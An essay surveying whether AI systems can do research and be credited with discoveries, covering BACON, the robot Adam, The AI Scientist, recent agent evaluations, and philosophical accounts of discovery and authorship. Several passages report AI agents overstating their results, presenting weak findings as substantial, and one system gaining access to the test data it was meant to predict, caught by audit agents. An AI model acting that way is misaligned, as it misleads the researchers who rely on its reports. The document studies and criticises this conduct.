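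The third concern is that AI advice may be too conservative. If thousands of laboratories consult the same few systems, they may move towards the same familiar combinations of ideas. Hao and colleagues found some evidence of narrowing in a 2026 study in *Nature*, which Khosrowi cites. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but the range of topics they covered as a group was about 5% smaller. The study covered AI tools of all kinds, so it doesn't show what effect AI recommendations in particular would have.

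Designers can also steer AI away from conventional ideas. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans built a system that can use information about who works on what to suggest "alien" hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to think of. This addresses the worry about conformity better than the worry about whether the ideas are worthwhile, because most ideas that nobody would think of are probably bad.

Khosrowi's last concern is about social, moral and political values. Machines may be poor at working out what people value, since scientific papers seldom state it. Some philosophers would go further and say a discovery is significant only if people played the right part in deciding that it is. On that view, no improvement in AI would entitle it to make that decision. Khosrowi doesn't take a side, but points out that the answer depends on the aim of science. If science aims only at truth, and machines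 find truths more efficiently than people, then machines should perhaps set much of the agenda. But if it aims at truths that matter to people, as Kitcher thinks, people have to stay closely involved.

One solution is for people to set the goals and for machines to find the best way to reach them. That would suit the later stages of Kitcher's ideal discussion, where experts estimate each project's chances of success. Khosrowi objects that people often discover what they value as the research goes on. In machine learning, for example, researchers built systems to make accurate predictions about loans and criminal offending, and many of them only later came to see fairness as a research problem in its own right. If a committee had fixed the field's goals at the start, it might have asked only for accuracy.

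## What would an AI have to do to count as a researcher?

A machine could be a researcher even if people set its goals and it did everything else, because many human researchers don't choose their goals either. A new doctoral student often gets a question from a supervisor, and a chemist at a drug company works on the diseases the company has picked. We call them researchers because they have to work out how to reach those goals. Philosophers long doubted that a machine could do even that, because they thought the most important part of the job followed no rules.

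### Are there rules for having ideas?

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the "context of discovery", in which scientists think of an idea, from the "context of justification", in which they defend it. He left the study of discovery to psychologists. Popper also thought that people could use logic to test a theory but not to invent one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers call this view the "discovery machine objection".

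The objection is weaker than it sounds. If an idea's origin has no bearing on its merit, scientists should test a program's idea as they would a person's. People can also build a machine that has ideas without writing down rules for having them. Language models regularly propose hypotheses, though their makers never wrote such rules.

Herbert Simon, one of BACON's creators, thought that having ideas was ordinary problem-solving, which he described as a search through a space of possibilities. The searcher begins in one state, wants to reach another, and has a set of permitted moves. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces. In science, they might be formulas, and a move might combine two formulas into a new one. Trying every possibility usually takes too long, so the searcher relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest promising moves without guaranteeing a solution.

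BACON's main heuristics were very simple:

- If a quantity is constant, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, try dividing one by the other.
- If one rises as the other falls, try multiplying them.

The program starts with each planet's distance from the sun (D), in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to complete an orbit (P), in years. These data are enough to recover Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619.

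| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The square of a planet's period is therefore proportional to the cube of its distance.

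The obvious objection is that people had already chosen the variables. They didn't give BACON the planets' colours or their number of moons. Even listing distances from the sun depended on Copernicus, who had put the sun in the middle. With two variables and whole-number powers from −3 to 3, there are only 48 formulas of this kind to consider, compared with about 282 million for ten variables.

An experiment that Simon and Yulin Qin published in 1990 supports both sides. They gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers measured, and four of them found Kepler's law. This suggests that, as Simon believed, the search takes no special genius. But Kepler had been looking for such a relation since the 1590s, so much of the difficulty must have been in arriving at the right figures to compare. Simon's account is much better at explaining how a researcher might search a space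 of possibilities than at explaining where that space comes from.

### Questions, hypotheses and tests

Takagi divides research into forming questions, generating hypotheses and verifying them. Takagi's ideal artificial researcher would do all three in any field, from history to physics, without human intervention or preparation.

Takagi points out that a machine needs a question before it can propose a hypothesis, and a hypothesis before it can run a test. Nobody knows the minimum it would need to come up with a question. People get questions from odd data, conflicts between theory and observation, or a new technique they want to use. The hospital's agent had instructions to look for unknown effects of drugs. A fully autonomous agent might notice by itself that patients on one ward break more bones, and ask why. It would also have to drop its question if a better one turned up halfway through,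 which an agent with a single fixed goal is unlikely to do.

A hypothesis is a predicted answer. Machine learning is largely about prediction, so researchers have automated this component most. But a question at the edge of knowledge may be unlike anything in the training data, and nobody has the answer to check the prediction against. A fully autonomous AI would also have to build the space of possible answers itself, which BACON's makers did for it. For example, an agent that can only pair drugs with diagnoses cannot propose that the ward has slippery floors.

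Verification means choosing a test that suits the hypothesis, preparing it, carrying it out and interpreting the result. A mathematical claim needs a proof, while a claim about causes usually needs an intervention. Preparation can include buying chemicals, training animals, applying to an ethics committee or building a new instrument. Takagi thought it almost infeasible for a machine to do all this from scratch. Interpretation is hard too, because a failed test could mean that the hypothesis is false, that the instrument is faulty or that a clerk swapped two drug codes.

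No human meets this standard in full. Scientists rely on teachers, suppliers and technicians, and hardly any could work in both history and physics. Takagi accepts that a machine, like a person, may need basic knowledge before it starts. King offers a more practical scale of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a system chooses experiments and learns from them, but people set the question and the range of experiments. At Level 4, it forms its own smaller questions and runs a research programme within a broad field that people have set. At Level 5, it identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods without human help. King stresses that the levels don't measure merit, since a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces rubbish.

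A good doctoral student works at about Level 4, and it seems fair to ask the same of an AI. Given a broad question, it should choose its own hypotheses and tests, and notice when they aren't working.

### Adam's yeast

King's robot Adam was the first system to run this cycle in a physical laboratory. It studied baker's yeast, which biologists knew must make certain enzymes because it carried out the chemical reactions that need them. They didn't know which genes encoded those enzymes. King's team reported Adam's results in *Science* in 2009.

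To find a yeast gene that might encode a particular enzyme, Adam looked for genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then for similar genes in yeast. It used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to predict what should happen if a candidate gene did encode the enzyme. For example, a strain without the gene might grow poorly, and feeding it a particular chemical might help. Adam then chose the strains and chemicals and measured how well the yeast grew. Technicians only had to supply materials and remove waste.

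Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its results supported 12 of the hypotheses. The team searched the literature and found that biologists already had strong evidence for six of the 20, but this evidence was missing from Adam's database. The team also checked some of the results by hand. In one case, Adam had linked three genes to a single enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, which may have solved a puzzle about 50 years old.

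In a letter to *Science* that June, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote that machines might contribute to what Kuhn called normal science, which works within an accepted framework, but that they saw no way for a machine to cause a scientific revolution. King's team had already described the knowledge Adam produced as modest but not trivial. Anderson and Abrahams were right that Adam was nowhere near causing a revolution, but hardly any human scientist has caused one either, so their test identifies great scientists rather than researchers in general.

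A better objection is that the answers were implicit in the way people had set up the problem. Every hypothesis had the form "this gene encodes that enzyme", and with about 6,000 yeast genes and 13 enzymes, there were only about 78,000 possible hypotheses. In that respect Adam was like BACON. But Adam had to grow yeast to test its hypotheses, and couldn't have found the answers by rearranging the data it started with.

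Adam also bears on whether a machine without intentions can *attempt* to find something out. If an attempt requires a conscious wish to know, Adam made none, and the attempt belonged to King's team. In a weaker sense, a system attempts to answer a question if it chooses its actions because they should help to answer it, and changes them when they don't. A thermometer does neither, while Adam picked experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses and dropped the hypotheses that failed. The weaker sense is more useful here because we can check for it by watching what the system does.

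### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, works only on a computer, but it covers more of the job than Adam did. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how the original version gets from an idea to a paper:

1. People give it a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. It proposes research ideas and scores each for interest, novelty and feasibility.
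2. It searches a database of papers and discards any idea that looks too much like existing work.
3. It plans experiments and edits the program to run them. If the code fails, it can try again up to four times. It takes notes on each result and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
4. It writes the paper section by section from its notes, then searches for other papers to cite.
5. A language model reviews the paper, and the system can use the review when it thinks of new ideas.

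Each paper cost less than $15. Lu and colleagues called this the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system themselves by using it to look for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. They had to write the starting program and supply two example ideas, though they had expected to need only a prompt. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment meant to save energy reported better accuracy but used more computing power. The system labelled a well-established technique as novel, and at least one manuscript contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the quality of the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they were impressed that a paper took only about 3.5 hours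 of human work.

An undergraduate's rushed project can still be research, so these faults are only weak evidence that the system isn't doing research. The experiment that worked against its own goal is stronger evidence, because a system that treats such a result as a success has stopped trying to answer its question, even in the weaker sense of trying.

The second version no longer needs a starting program. It tries several versions of an experiment at once, repairs those that crash and builds on the most promising. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper got an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. It tested a method for helping neural networks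 combine familiar parts into new wholes, and found that the method didn't help. Yamada and colleagues noticed inaccurate captions in the paper and a possible overlap between its data sets.

This was a milestone, but the bar for acceptance was low. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, we would expect about two of three submissions to get in, with a 97% chance that at least one does. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

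People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking that the code did what the idea required. Lu and colleagues reply that this only saved money, because the system would have written the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true, but someone still had to tell the good papers from the rest. A supervisor who found the three that worked among a student's 50 papers would have done an important part of the verification.

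King instead complains that producing papers is not the same as scientific insight, which demands new concepts and a search for fundamental anomalies. Anderson and Abrahams made a similar objection to Adam, and both objections have the same weakness, which is that most published research by people doesn't contain a new concept.

### Recent tests

These papers came from models that are now well out of date. Newer models are much better at the engineering, and recent tests have focused on whether they can do the other parts of research.

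*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. AI models had to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as one human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models hadn't seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could use a different method, and Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement they achieved. For example, if the human method raised a test score from 50 to 60, a method that raised it to 51.5 would get 15%.

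That was the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so the test no longer mainly measured invention in their case.

Epoch's test counts a method as new if it is new to the model. This makes sense because nobody can prepare a comparison with a method that hasn't been invented yet, but it means a model could score 100% without adding to human knowledge. The test is also harsh, because it compares models with a published success. Many human researchers who spent the same money looking for a new training method would probably achieve very little. A model that scores 2% has failed to match a good discovery, but it may still have done research.

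In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task, which was to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

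The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Each gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems.

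Kirgis and colleagues define the hard part of research as choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to start again. That is close to the standard for a doctoral student. Their definition leaves out forming the main question, because people supplied it. The judges may have been biased, since they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Two projects is also a very small sample. But conference peer review, the alternative, has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

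By Takagi's definition, these agents did research, but badly. Kirgis and colleagues' results are better evidence about whether agents are good researchers than about whether they count as researchers. A laboratory would want to know how good they are before handing over a project.

Anthropic published a much more impressive figure in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

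Such a percentage depends on what it counts. Suppose a company has nine projects that take a day each and one that takes 91 days. If an AI leads the nine short ones, it leads 90% of the projects but only 9% of the days of work. The percentage also depends on whether "leading" means choosing the goal or only deciding what to do next once someone else has chosen it. The Decoder reports that in June, Anthropic said people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That seems to conflict with the 26%, unless the few decisions people make shape most of the work.

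The category is also broad, since development includes a lot of engineering. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the engineering in projects where they failed at the research. A company could therefore hand much of its research and development to AI before any AI could answer an open question well. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if Anthropic measured both months the same way. Having people check a sample of the ratings would also help, because the models in Epoch's test overstated their own results.

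| Source | What counts as success | Who or what judges it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A paper good enough for a workshop | Reviewers who don't know which papers are AI-written | One of three |
| Owen and Bye | A training method as good as a recent human one | Measured improvement | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A paper good enough for a leading conference | The authors of the original study | None of two |
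| Anthropic | Leading work, under supervision | Anthropic's models | 26% of the work |

Each row of the table measures something different, so the rows don't show a trend in AI's abilities. The newest models may well do better on the middle two tests. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's general ranking of AI capabilities.

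### Is something missing in natural science?

All these tests took place on computers, where a failed experiment costs little and results come quickly. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that current systems are badly suited to natural science and that bigger models won't fix this. They exempt mathematics because a proof checker can detect a mistake within seconds, so AI's successes there are not evidence against their argument. A new battery material, by contrast, may take months to make, and an expert must then interpret the measurements.

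Bisht and colleagues give several reasons. People still choose the problem, and AI draws them towards problems that are easy to measure. Published papers leave out failed experiments and the practical skills needed to make experiments work, so models never learn them. Training a model to give answers that people like also pushes it towards conventional ideas.

To test the last point, the team asked 12 models for hypotheses that would extend recent papers. Ten hypotheses about materials science from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models. So a laboratory that consults several AI systems gets less variety than it might expect. It is unclear whether 3.6 is low, because ten human experts who had read the same paper might also think alike.

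The evidence about changing course is more worrying. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw in machine learning.

King, however, says that progress towards the Nobel Turing Challenge is ahead of schedule. On this view, machines can already do each part of science, and the remaining problem is to join them. King points out that science suits AI in some ways, since nature doesn't try to deceive anyone and most scientific problems need little knowledge of the wider world.

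They disagree less than this suggests. King accepts that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist, and that today's systems rarely decide which problems are important. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI scientists may be possible. Both want a system that keeps a lasting record of how likely each hypothesis is and updates it after every experiment, and both want to preserve negative results. They disagree mostly over whether this counts as joining existing parts or as a change of design. King's prediction also has a deadline of 2050, so it could come true even if today's systems have all the faults that Bisht and colleagues describe.

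In the search that found the ART system in viruses, Claude's agent noticed a repeating pattern that nobody had told it to look for. This is some evidence against one of the pessimists' worries, that models overlook anomalies. But people had chosen the family of enzymes, and working out what the system does will probably take laboratory experiments.

Bisht and colleagues also require more autonomy from an AI than we require from human researchers. They call an AI a "co-scientist" if people specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the experiments or interpret the results. But a theoretical physicist who leaves the instruments and experiments to others is still a researcher. Working alone therefore isn't a good test of whether a machine does research, though it matters for cost and safety.

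An AI working alone may not produce the best science either. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which scientists can choose or rewrite each hypothesis while agents carry out the analysis. The system predicted the effects of changes in proteins better when an expert steered it than when it ran by itself. Without steering, it still classified variable stars more accurately than a model built on expert-designed features (scores of 86.2% and 83.6%).

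The project also shows how a research system might catch its own mistakes. During one investigation, the system gained access to the test data it was supposed to predict, which would have made its results look better than they were. A separate set of AI agents that audit the records exposed the problem. Queen and colleagues then went back to an earlier stage, closed the loophole and ran the work again. AI reviewers also found many of the faults in Kirgis and colleagues' two projects, but there the agents had to decide for themselves how to respond, and they kept going.

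## Who made the discovery when an AI found it?

When people choose the question, steer the AI and check what it produces, it can be hard to say who made the discovery. Claude played a large part in two famous proofs in late 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge, "with AI's help". Twelve days after that proof appeared, Anthropic posted a solution to another famous problem, and this time the paper had Claude's name on it.

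The RAND commentary predicted in 2025 that scientists would pass their ideas through language models so often that it would be hard to work out how much credit the model deserved. Good records of who did what would help, but they wouldn't settle every case, because philosophers disagree about what a discoverer has to do.

### Accounts that require mental abilities

In early 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an hit pieces of clay figures. Archaeologists worked out that the pieces belonged to a buried army guarding the tomb of China's first emperor. Most people would not say the farmers made a scientific discovery. But Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins did make one in 2004, when they found the fossil *Tiktaalik* in the Canadian Arctic. They had predicted where to look for an animal intermediate between fish and four-legged land animals, and had searched for years. *Tiktaalik*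 had the fins and scales of a fish, but also a neck and sturdy ribs.

In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) attributes such differences to the discoverer's abilities. She argues that discovery is an achievement that takes competence and self-reflection. Her competence principle requires a finding to be linked to, or to express, the finder's competence in the field. Someone might show this by reaching the finding through reasoning that experts would recognise, or by explaining afterwards why it is important. Her meta-reflection principle adds that the finder should have some insight into that competence. She accepts that AI can generate hypotheses and suggest new directions, but concludes that current models don't meet these standards.

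Other philosophers often cited on this side of the argument make narrower claims. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, compares animal problem-solving with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Psychologists who study insight in animals look for the ability to try out actions in the mind and for general knowledge of how things work. AlphaGo has something like the first, since it simulates many games before it moves, but it lacks the second. For example, it can't adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners of the board. Halina leaves open what this implies about scientific discovery, and only later writers turned general knowledge into a requirement.

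Stuart, in *The Role of Imagination in Social Scientific Discovery*, treats discovery as an act of interpretation. On this view, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by interpreting the bacteria-free area around the mould on his dish, and the mould itself only triggered the discovery. To count as a discovery, an interpretation must also be new and solve a significant theoretical problem. Stuart accepts that machines can do this if sorting things into categories counts as interpretation, and assumes that they can make quantitative discoveries.

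The harder case is ethnography, in which researchers observe and interview people to find out why they live as they do. In 1977 Rosabeth Kanter found that company secretaries had learned to serve one boss's needs so well that they became less fit for any other job. Such work requires a researcher to distinguish what people say from what they mean, since a secretary may say "I'm fine" when she isn't. The researcher must also work out people's reasons and notice where their outlook differs from her own. Stuart argues that all this takes imagination. That limits the kinds of discovery a machine without imagination can make, but it doesn't rule out machine discovery altogether.

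### Sharing the credit

Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi argued in 2022 that looking for a single discoverer is usually a mistake. They think a group makes the discovery, and its members contribute in different ways and to different degrees. Physicists already assign authorship in a similar way. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors.

Clark and Khosrowi imagine Eric, a research assistant who knows no biochemistry. He follows instructions to calculate distances and angles within a protein and work out its shape. Nobody else on the team could do this as quickly or accurately. He then gives his results to the lead researcher, who decides what they mean. It seems wrong to call Eric the main discoverer, but also wrong to treat him as equipment. Clark and Khosrowi think we should judge AlphaFold, which does a similar job, in the same way.

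They suggest six features for deciding who belongs to the group and how much credit each member deserves:

| Feature | What to ask | AlphaFold's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much difference did it make? | A lot, since finding many of the structures would have taken far longer without it |
| Redundancy | Could something else easily have replaced it? | No, since few institutions could afford to train a rival |
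| Time and effort | How much work did it take? | A great deal of computing |
| Directness | How closely did it bear on this discovery? | Very closely |
| Originality | Did it bring anything new? | Yes, it made connections that people hadn't |
| Leadership and independence | Did the contributor set the aims and run the project? | No |

No single feature is necessary or sufficient for counting as the discoverer. For example, a funder's money may make a big difference, but another funder could often have supplied it.

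One objection to crediting AlphaFold is that the people who built it deserve all the credit. Clark and Khosrowi reply that our parents and teachers make our achievements possible without earning all the credit for them. AlphaFold's engineers chose how it would learn, but not the method of prediction it ended up with. Another objection is that there is no point in crediting something that can't appreciate it. Clark and Khosrowi answer that leaving the machine out would give people credit for work they didn't do, as when an author takes all the credit for a ghostwriter's work.

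This account describes large scientific projects well, but as Clark and Khosrowi admit, it has no rule for weighing the six features. Redundancy also reduces a contributor's credit. Suppose three companies each have a model that could prove a certain theorem. The model that proves it first gets less credit because the others could easily have replaced it, even though it did the same work it would have done without rivals. That might suit a funder deciding what to pay for, but it is a strange way to decide who discovered something.

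### Revealing and bridging gaps

Duede and Friedman (2025) argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that a discoverer is whoever or whatever reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge. They don't think a discoverer needs any of the mental abilities that other philosophers have proposed. To reveal a gap is to uncover something that existing knowledge can't accommodate. To bridge one is to solve a problem that people have already specified, as the discoverers of *Tiktaalik* did.

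Duede and Friedman's main example of revealing a gap is the first pulsar. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year PhD student at Cambridge, was monitoring the charts from a new radio telescope. She noticed "scruff" that kept coming from one patch of sky, collected more data and told her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The signal turned out to come from a new kind of star. Hewish won a share of the Nobel Prize in 1974 and Bell Burnell did not, which many people thought unjust. Duede and Friedman point out that at first she could neither explain the signal nor tell whether it fitted astrophysical theory. They argue that if the competence principle were true, she would not have discovered the pulsar, a conclusion they consider absurd.

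The example is less decisive than they think. Bell Burnell had helped build the telescope and had learned to tell radio sources from interference on about 30 metres of chart paper a day. She noticed the scruff because she knew what the charts normally looked like. Bergamaschi Ganapini could therefore reply that the finding did express competence, though not the kind needed to explain a pulsar. The example works only against a stricter principle, that the discoverer must understand what the finding means from the start.

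Their example of an AI bridging a gap is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a new rule for packing objects into boxes. In the online version of this problem, the objects arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one without knowing what comes next. A standard rule called best-fit puts each object in the box where it leaves the least space.

Suppose each box holds 10 units and the objects have sizes 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2, in that order. The 6 goes into box A and leaves 4 units free. The 5 doesn't fit there, so it goes into box B and leaves 5 units free. Best-fit puts the 3 into A, leaving 1 unit free, and the 4 into B, also leaving 1. The 2 then needs a third box. If the packer had put the 3 into B, the 4 would have filled A, the 2 would have filled B, and two boxes would have been enough.

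FunSearch searched for a rule that would do better on average. A language model wrote a short piece of code that scored each box for the next object. Another program ran the code on test sequences, discarded code that didn't work, and kept the best versions in a database. The language model then received some of those versions and wrote new ones intended to improve on them. After about a million rounds, FunSearch had found a rule that packs objects tightly, except where that would leave small, useless gaps. Duede and Friedman say that mathematicians knew there must be better rules but didn't know what they were.

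Duede and Friedman also imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts the structure of a protein human techniques can't map. An automated process then uses that structure to design a cure for baldness. They think it would be very odd to deny that the structure had been discovered. That seems right, but it leaves open who or what discovered it. Clark and Khosrowi could agree that there was a discovery and attribute it to a group that included AlphaFold's engineers.

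The table applies each account to the same cases.

| Case | Mental abilities | Sharing the credit | Gaps in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmers and the clay army | No, because they used no archaeological skill | Perhaps a small share | No, because they exposed it by accident |
| Bell Burnell and the pulsar | Yes, if skill in reading the charts is enough | A large share, with Hewish and others | Yes, she revealed a gap |
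| Eric and the protein structures | No, because he knows no biochemistry | A share, but not the largest | Unclear |
| AlphaFold and the protein structures | No | A share, with its engineers and users | Yes, at least for the imagined version |
| FunSearch and the packing rule | No | A share, with its designers | Yes, it bridged a gap |

### Are calculators discoverers too?

Eric's case is unclear because Duede and Friedman need to avoid counting calculators as discoverers. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, which fills a kind of gap in knowledge. Duede and Friedman reply that calculators only speed up work that people could in principle do themselves. FunSearch's builders, by contrast, could not have found its rule without it.

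Whether people could have done the same work by hand doesn't settle whether an AI made a discovery. A language model's work consists of a huge number of simple calculations, which people with unlimited time could in principle do by hand. They couldn't do so in practice, but that is also true of some ordinary computing. In October 2024, a volunteer project called GIMPS found the largest prime number then known, which has 41,024,320 digits. Nobody could have checked it by hand, yet the project credits Luke Durant, the volunteer who ran the search, and not Durant's computers.

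Duede and Friedman also say that the AI systems "figured out" how to bridge the gap in a way a calculator could not. That may be true, but figuring something out sounds a lot like a mental ability.

They could avoid the problem by asking who or what supplied the method. People gave the prime-hunting computers a complete procedure. Nobody gave FunSearch its packing rule or told AlphaFold how to predict a structure from a protein's sequence. This test excludes calculators without requiring any claim about minds. It also distinguishes AlphaFold from Eric, who followed other people's instructions.

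It doesn't work as well when someone reveals a gap. The telescope's chart recorder drew the pulsar's signal before Bell Burnell saw it. We don't call the recorder the discoverer, obviously because it drew everything the same way, while she singled out that signal as odd and followed it up. So the gap account does require a discoverer to be able to treat something as out of place and investigate it. This is a modest requirement that a machine can meet without knowing any astrophysics. Claude's agent arguably met it when it followed up the repeating pattern in viruses.

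### Do these claims about AI still hold?

Claims about what AI lacks can go out of date quickly. Halina was right that AlphaGo's knowledge was limited to Go, but Claude has contributed to both number theory and biology. The old description still fits some systems, such as AlphaFold, which does only one kind of job.

Stuart's example is also much easier for current models. Given some context, a language model can suggest several things a tired secretary might mean by "I'm fine". We could still ask whether it imagines being in her position or draws on what people have written about similar situations. For an ethnographer who wanted to use its suggestions, the more practical question is whether they hold up in later interviews and observations.

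Models can now explain their findings too. Anthropic credits an unreleased version of Claude with a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, the function behind the Riemann hypothesis. Claude found it over two sessions, producing 31 million tokens (words or parts of words), and Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it did so. Duede and Friedman argue that nobody can know whether the reasons a language model gives are its real ones. They add that scientists often can't say how they reached their ideas either. August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene had come to him in a dream, and we have no way to check. Mathematicians can still learn from a good explanation even if it doesn't accurately describe how the result was found.

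Bergamaschi Ganapini's demand for insight into one's own competence has held up better, because the agents that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested overstated their results. Human scientists also misjudge how good their evidence is, as the failed replications in psychology showed. An AI's overstatements are a good reason to check what it reports, but they give little reason to deny that it found something once the result has passed the checks.

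### Answering to other scientists

Scientists who discussed these arguments with Duede and Friedman often raised another objection, that a discoverer may need the standing to present a finding to the relevant scientific community. Standing could mean having colleagues' trust, taking part in giving and asking for reasons, or holding the right credentials. An AI might have every relevant ability and still lack standing, so on this view FunSearch's designers discovered the packing rule.

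Duede and Friedman answer with a variation on the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that fewer women died of fever after childbirth when doctors washed their hands. Most doctors rejected the finding. Duede and Friedman argue that someone entirely outside medicine who found the same thing and met the same response would still have made a discovery. As a compromise, they grant that most AI systems would fail a standing requirement, if there is one, but they see few principled reasons to keep denying standing to systems that make important contributions.

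The story is persuasive that a discoverer doesn't need trust or credentials, because whether other people listen can't change who found something. It is less persuasive that a discoverer doesn't need to give reasons, since the outsider could presumably defend the finding if anyone asked. Standing also brings duties to correct mistakes, hand over data and accept the consequences of fraud, so it is more than an honour that scientists can choose to grant. Claude can answer questions about a proof, perhaps better than some human authors. But it can't pay damages or lose a job, and the company that runs it may withdraw it.

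How much it matters who made a discovery depends on the field. Anyone with the right software can check a formal proof without trusting its author. Readers of a laboratory study have to trust that somebody did the experiments as described, so it matters more that a person takes responsibility for the study.

Duede and Friedman accept part of this, because they credit AI with discoveries without calling it a scientist, and they say they are not proposing to give it prizes. They also think that the abilities they reject as requirements for discovery are useful in science. Requiring scientists to explain why a finding matters before anyone else spends time on it filters out many weak claims. A good explanation also shows colleagues where to put money and effort. A laboratory run by machines would need some other way to filter claims and direct resources.

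The distinction fits AlphaFold well, since it may discover structures without being an AI scientist in King's sense. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold. The distinction is less clear for agents that run much of a project themselves. Khosrowi asks whether machine-learning systems already perform part of a researcher's role, which allows for answers between yes and no.

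### Who can be an author?

Journals had to decide quickly, because a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author within weeks of its release in November 2022. *Nature* and *Science* both ruled this out in January 2023. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, did the same that May. It has four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

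- making a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or revising it critically
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for the work

The committee excluded chatbots because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, a reason that applies whether or not they can have ideas. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging consensus among publishers to exclude them on the same grounds. They add that many journals now ask authors to declare how they used AI, but that nobody can enforce this and its effect on researchers' behavior is unclear.

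In practice, accountability falls on people. The preprint server arXiv has decided to sanction researchers whose papers contain unchecked AI errors, such as references to works that don't exist. Banning a researcher gives them a reason to check the references next time, while banning a language model would just lead people to use another one.

A journal can therefore refuse to list an AI as an author and still accept that it made the discovery. But an author list that names only people may mislead readers about who did the work. Jimenez and colleagues suggest building on schemes such as CRediT, which sorts contributions to a paper into 14 roles, to record what AI agents did without making them responsible for it. They also suggest attaching a machine-readable record of how AI contributed and code that lets others rerun the work. This is close to what Clark and Khosrowi want, except that the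 record would describe contributions without weighing them.

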